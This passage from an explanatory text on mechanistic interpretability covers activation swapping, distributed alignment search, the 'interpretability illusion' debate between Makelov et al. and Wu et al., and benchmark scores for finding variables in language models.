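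A stricter control restores c's average activation over many sentences instead of the saved activation. The average contains no information about this subject's number, so if restoring it recovers as much accuracy, the network didn't need c to supply the number. In the earlier toy network, zeroing component A lowered accuracy by 50 points, and restoring its average value of 5 would recover all 50.

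Success still leaves open what c carries, because the saved activation contains everything that was in c, including number.

### Swapping in an activation from another input

An interchange intervention changes the content of c. The base sentence is "the boy near the cars", and each row of the table gives a different replacement for c's activation.

| Replacement | Prediction if c carries number to the verb | What another result would suggest |
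|---|---|---|
| c's activation on "the boys near the cars" | The network now prefers "greet" | The network doesn't take number from c alone |
| c's activation on "the guy near the cars" | Still "greets" | Something other than number caused the change |
| c's activation on the base sentence itself | No change at all | The code is faulty |
| The normal activation plus a random change of the same size | Still "greets" | Any disturbance here can change the verb |

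The component c might carry the expected answer instead of the number. A source such as "the keys near the cars" helps distinguish the two, because its likely next word is "are". If c carries the number, the swap should raise "greet" relative to "greets", whereas if c carries the answer, the swap should mainly raise "are".

The network may use c even if a swap fails. Suppose two components store number and either alone is enough, as under the OR rule. Swapping one gives $s = 1 - 1 = 0$, so the network picks a verb at random even though it uses both components.

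### A stress test of attention heads

In June 2026, Quirke applied restoration and swapping to attention heads that had already passed the usual ablation and probing tests. The heads came from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, and included the Qwen arithmetic head that turned out to support the answer. The models answered five kinds of questions that require computation: arithmetic, number comparison, digit properties, dates and clock times. They also answered factual questions as a comparison.

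For each model and kind of question, Quirke zeroed every head in turn and looked for heads whose ablation harmed that kind more than any other. The five best formed a set. Ablating the set was clearly selective in 13 of 18 combinations of model and kind of question. A linear readout from the five heads could also identify the kind of question with 76% to 93% accuracy, but random heads from the same layers separated the kinds at least as well, so the readout did not help find the heads that mattered.

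The most detailed case is Qwen on questions about what time it is some hours before or after a given time. Ablating the five heads lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 1.875 nats, equivalent to cutting its probability to about 15% of its former value. The largest loss on any other kind of question was 0.486 nats. Restoring the leading head's normal activations in the prompt repaired 82% of the ablation damage, compared with 6% when they were restored over the answer. These results are what one would expect of a head that reads whether to add or subtract.

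Quirke then moved the head's activations from an addition prompt into a matched subtraction prompt, which raised the log-probability of the source prompt's answer by 1.209 nats. In a control, a source prompt with the same operation as the target but a different surface form raised the source answer's log-probability by 1.338 nats, so the first increase is not good evidence that the head transferred the instruction to add. Other candidate answers also became more probable, including impossible ones. Quirke concludes that the head carried broad content from the prompt rather than the operation. This is plausible for a head in the first layer, which has access only to the words themselves.

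The other heads whose contribution lay in the prompt also failed to transfer a computation:

| Model and questions | Share of damage repaired from the prompt | Change in the source answer (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, clock times | 0.82 | +1.209 |
| Llama, comparing numbers | 0.95 | −0.210 |
| Llama, properties of digits | 1.00 | +0.001 |
| Mistral, dates | 1.02 | +0.001 |
| Mistral, comparing numbers | 0.95 | +0.126 |

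In the last row, the swap moved the margin between the source answer and the correct answer by 0.236 nats, but a control source that required the same comparison moved it by 0.279 nats.

Restoring the Mistral date head's own activations fully repaired the damage, but substituting activations from a prompt with the opposite question did not change the model's answers. The head may carry something that the two prompts share, such as the dates themselves. Or the later layers may only need a normal value there, as with the register tokens in image models. Quirke ablated heads by setting them to zero, so mean ablation would help distinguish these explanations.

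### What the failed transfers do not show

A swap that changes nothing might mean the method can't detect a transferable state, so Quirke tested the method on states known to exist. One was a function vector, a direction averaged over examples of a task. When Quirke added it to Qwen's activations on prompts that didn't specify the task, the success rate on comparison questions rose from 0.267 to 0.800. The same vector had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite.

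The other test used a small transformer that Quirke trained on addition and subtraction modulo 10. One of three copies stored the operation compactly at the word that specified it. In that copy, the intervention raised the rate at which the model followed the inserted operation from 0.04 to 0.94, compared with 0.33 for the strongest control of the same size. The other two copies formed no strong state of this kind, so they could not be used to test the method.

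The failed transfers involved attention heads in large models whose prompts gave a competing instruction, and neither test covers that case. Quirke therefore doesn't claim that a transferable state is absent. The state could also be in feed-forward blocks, in the residual stream or spread over several heads. The full set of controls covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and computation, with 25 questions of each kind. Most of the head results have no confidence intervals.

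Quirke also tested a direction in the residual stream, using Qwen prompts of the form $(a \pm b) \times c$. The direction separated plus from minus very well, but adding it never produced the other operation's answer in 32 trials from plus to minus and 32 from minus to plus. The 95% upper bound on the success rate was 10.9%, well below the 30% Quirke had set in advance as an effect worth detecting. In one of the two sets of trials, the edit barely changed the output, so that half of the result is weaker.

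### Swapping only the part that carries the variable

Whole-component swaps also move everything else in c. To test the claim about Z more precisely, one can swap only the direction $v$ that supposedly carries it:

$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + v\,v^\top (h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}}),$$

where $v$ has length 1. This gives the base activation the source's value along $v$ and leaves every perpendicular direction as it was.

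Researchers often find $v$ with distributed alignment search (DAS). As Grant and colleagues describe it, DAS keeps the network's weights fixed and trains a transformation of the activations until swaps change the output as the high-level model predicts. Researchers then test the result on new pairs of inputs.

If the base is singular and in the present tense, and the source is plural and in the past tense, the swap should give "greet", not "greeted". If $v$ is the only place in c that holds the verb's number, swapping everything in c except $v$ should leave that number unchanged. A direction fitted to scrambled labels is another control.

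### How a successful swap can mislead

A subspace swap can change the answer exactly as predicted, but through a route that the network never uses. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this happens, and *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example with three coordinates.

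On input A, the activation is $h_A = (2, 0, 1)$, and on input B it is $h_B = (0, 0, 0)$. The output is $h_2 + h_3$, so it is 1 for A and 0 for B. The first coordinate differs between the inputs but doesn't affect the output, so it is disconnected. The second could change the output, but it is 0 on both inputs, so it is dormant. Only the third both differs between the inputs and affects the output, so it accounts for the whole difference in output.

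Now swap from A into B along $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. The projection of $h_A - h_B$ on $v$ is $2/\sqrt{2} = \sqrt{2}$, and multiplying this by $v$ gives a change of $(1, 1, 0)$. Swapping each part separately shows what went wrong:

| Part swapped from A into B | New activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | $(2, 0, 0)$ | 0 |
| Second coordinate | $(0, 0, 0)$ | 0 |
| Direction $v$ | $(1, 1, 0)$ | 1 |
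| Third coordinate | $(0, 0, 1)$ | 1 |
| Everything | $(2, 0, 1)$ | 1 |

The swap along $v$ reads the difference from the disconnected coordinate and writes it into the dormant one. It produces the right answer even though the third coordinate, which the network normally uses, is unchanged.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 small on the name task, in which the model should answer with the name that has appeared only once. The variable was which of the two names came first. They used DAS to find one direction in the feed-forward block of layer 8, which earlier work had found to contribute little, and another in the residual stream after that layer. The table shows how much of the logit difference between the right and wrong names each swap removed. A value above 100% means that the average preference reversed. The share of answers that changed is in brackets.

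| What they swapped | Feed-forward block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% (4.2%) | 140.7% (74.8%) |
| Only its connected part | 13.5% (0.2%) | 127.5% (63.1%) |
| The whole activation | −8% (0.0%) | 123.6% (54.8%) |

The feed-forward block turns 3,072 neuron activations into 768 outputs, so at least three quarters of the activation dimensions have no effect on anything later. The learned direction in this block lost most of its effect when the part lying in those disconnected dimensions was removed, and swapping the whole block's activations slightly strengthened the right answer. In the residual stream, the swap worked with the learned direction, with its connected part alone, and with the whole activation. The connected part there is an approximation, based on what three heads known to copy the name can read.

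Another possible explanation is that the block contains two genuine signals about name order that normally cancel out. Makelov and colleagues think this is less likely, partly because they found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random matrices. A network is unlikely to have learned to store name order in random weights.

### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed DAS, responded within two months with *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They reject the word "illusion" and argue that the test can also reject a good explanation. Their example is a toy network from the original paper, which turns a number $x$ into $(x, 0, x)$ and outputs $2h_2 + h_3 = x$. Makelov and colleagues treat the third coordinate as the faithful direction. Its connected part is $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. When Wu and colleagues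 swap from $x = 5$ into $x = 1$ along this part, the output is 1.8 instead of 5. Only 20% of the effect remains, so the faithful direction fails the test.

That figure depends on leaving the connected part at its reduced length. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling it to length 1 would make the loss larger, but with the swap formula above, the output becomes 5 and nothing is lost. The misleading direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ has the same connected part after rescaling, so it also passes. The test can't distinguish the two directions in this network because the output depends on only one direction in the hidden layer. Makelov and colleagues note that the distinction is artificial here, since rotating the coordinates can exchange the two roles.

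Wu and colleagues' more general point doesn't depend on this calculation. Ordinary inputs also vary along directions that later layers ignore, so a faithful direction will often have a disconnected part. Finding such a part is therefore not enough reason to dismiss a direction.

They also question the evidence from GPT-2. The direction in the feed-forward block changed only 4.2% of answers, which they regard as a failure to find anything. The logit difference can fall substantially without any change in behaviour. For example, if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by about half but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had argued in advance that a partial shift matters, because several components often contribute to the same task and three shifts of this size would change the answer.

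The original paper also reported the effect for facts, such as making a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Wu and colleagues object that each direction was trained and tested on a single pair of facts. Many directions could pass such a test, and passing it supports no high-level model beyond "return the source's answer".

Wu and colleagues repeated the name experiment and found the same location. Swaps in the residual stream after layer 8 changed the answer as predicted in 70% of cases, compared with 4% for swaps in the feed-forward block. They also trained a direction on each of layer 8's attention heads separately, and every head scored about 0%. Even the two heads that earlier work had singled out together scored below 20%. A claim that one head carries name order would therefore have failed, although the layer clearly contributes it.

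The two sides disagree less about the results than about what to call them. The claim that a network uses Z as carried by c requires the route to carry Z on ordinary inputs, which a dormant route doesn't do. Requiring a high share of changed answers would have ruled out the feed-forward direction, but it wouldn't work in general, because the swap in the three-coordinate example works perfectly. Swapping the whole component doesn't reveal the problem in that example either, because the real route lies in the same component.

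Makelov and colleagues recommend looking for directions in the residual stream, which every update to a word position passes through, and testing which components write and read the direction. Checking the size of the edit is not enough. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) notes that a swap along one direction is never longer than the full difference between the two activations, so an edit of normal size can still activate a pathway the model doesn't normally use. In the three-coordinate example, the edit has length 1.41 and the full difference has length 2.24.

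### How well do current methods find variables?

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark that scores methods by whether their swaps have the predicted effect. A method has to identify where in the network a variable is and which features of the activation carry it. For the sum 17 + 25, the high-level model might store whether to carry a one. Swapping in that variable's value from 30 + 47, which needs no carry, should change the answer from 42 to 32.

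The benchmark uses pairs of inputs that separate a variable from the answer. In multiple-choice questions, the base and source can differ in both the position of the right answer and the letters that label the choices. Replacing the base's position with the source's should make the model output the base's letter at that position, while replacing the answer should make it output the source's letter. Questions about cities test whether a method can change one attribute, such as the continent, without changing the country.

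The table gives the percentage of swaps with the predicted result, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets. The neuron method learns which neurons to swap, and the autoencoder method learns which features of a sparse autoencoder to swap.

| Variable and model | DAS | Neurons | Sparse autoencoder | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer position, Gemma-2 | 79 (96) | 56 (76) | 48 (57) | 43 (69) |
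| Answer letter, Gemma-2 | 95 (100) | 89 (100) | 76 (89) | 62 (100) |
| Continent, Gemma-2 | 75 (84) | 63 (65) | 64 (70) | 48 (64) |
| Country, Llama-3.1 | 54 (61) | 52 (61) | 51 (55) | 48 (53) |
| Carry, Gemma-2 | 31 (37) | 33 (45) | 32 (46) | 30 (36) |
| Carry, Llama-3.1 | 52 (66) | 52 (64) | 41 (60) | 35 (46) |

DAS had the best average score, or close to it, for every variable, partly because it learns its directions from the high-level model with the same kind of swap that the benchmark scores. Sparse autoencoder features were generally no better than neurons. No method found the carry variable convincingly, and Mueller and colleagues describe the Gemma-2 results as chance. These models may add without a carry variable, or they may store it in a nonlinear form. A high score in one layer also proves little. For the answer letter, swapping the whole activation worked every time in the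 best layer, but it would also have moved any other variable stored there.

Newer methods have raised some of these scores. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) describes activations by their local geometry instead of by directions that apply everywhere. Its features, learned without the high-level model, beat the earlier unsupervised ones and were often competitive with supervised methods.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports two extensions of DAS that add nonlinear steps. On Llama-3.1, the simpler one raised the average score from 75 to 84 for continents, from 58 to 70 for countries and from 63 to 72 for languages. On the carry, it scored 53, against 54 for DAS. The more complex version scored about the same on the city attributes.

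Higher scores from more flexible methods need extra care. Arad and colleagues warn that these methods may find variables that the model doesn't have, much as a powerful probe can memorise its labels. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* cites a result by Sutter and colleagues that a sufficiently flexible mapping can align any network with any algorithm. Running the same search on a network with random weights is a useful control. If the search scores nearly as well on that network, the search itself may have produced the original match.
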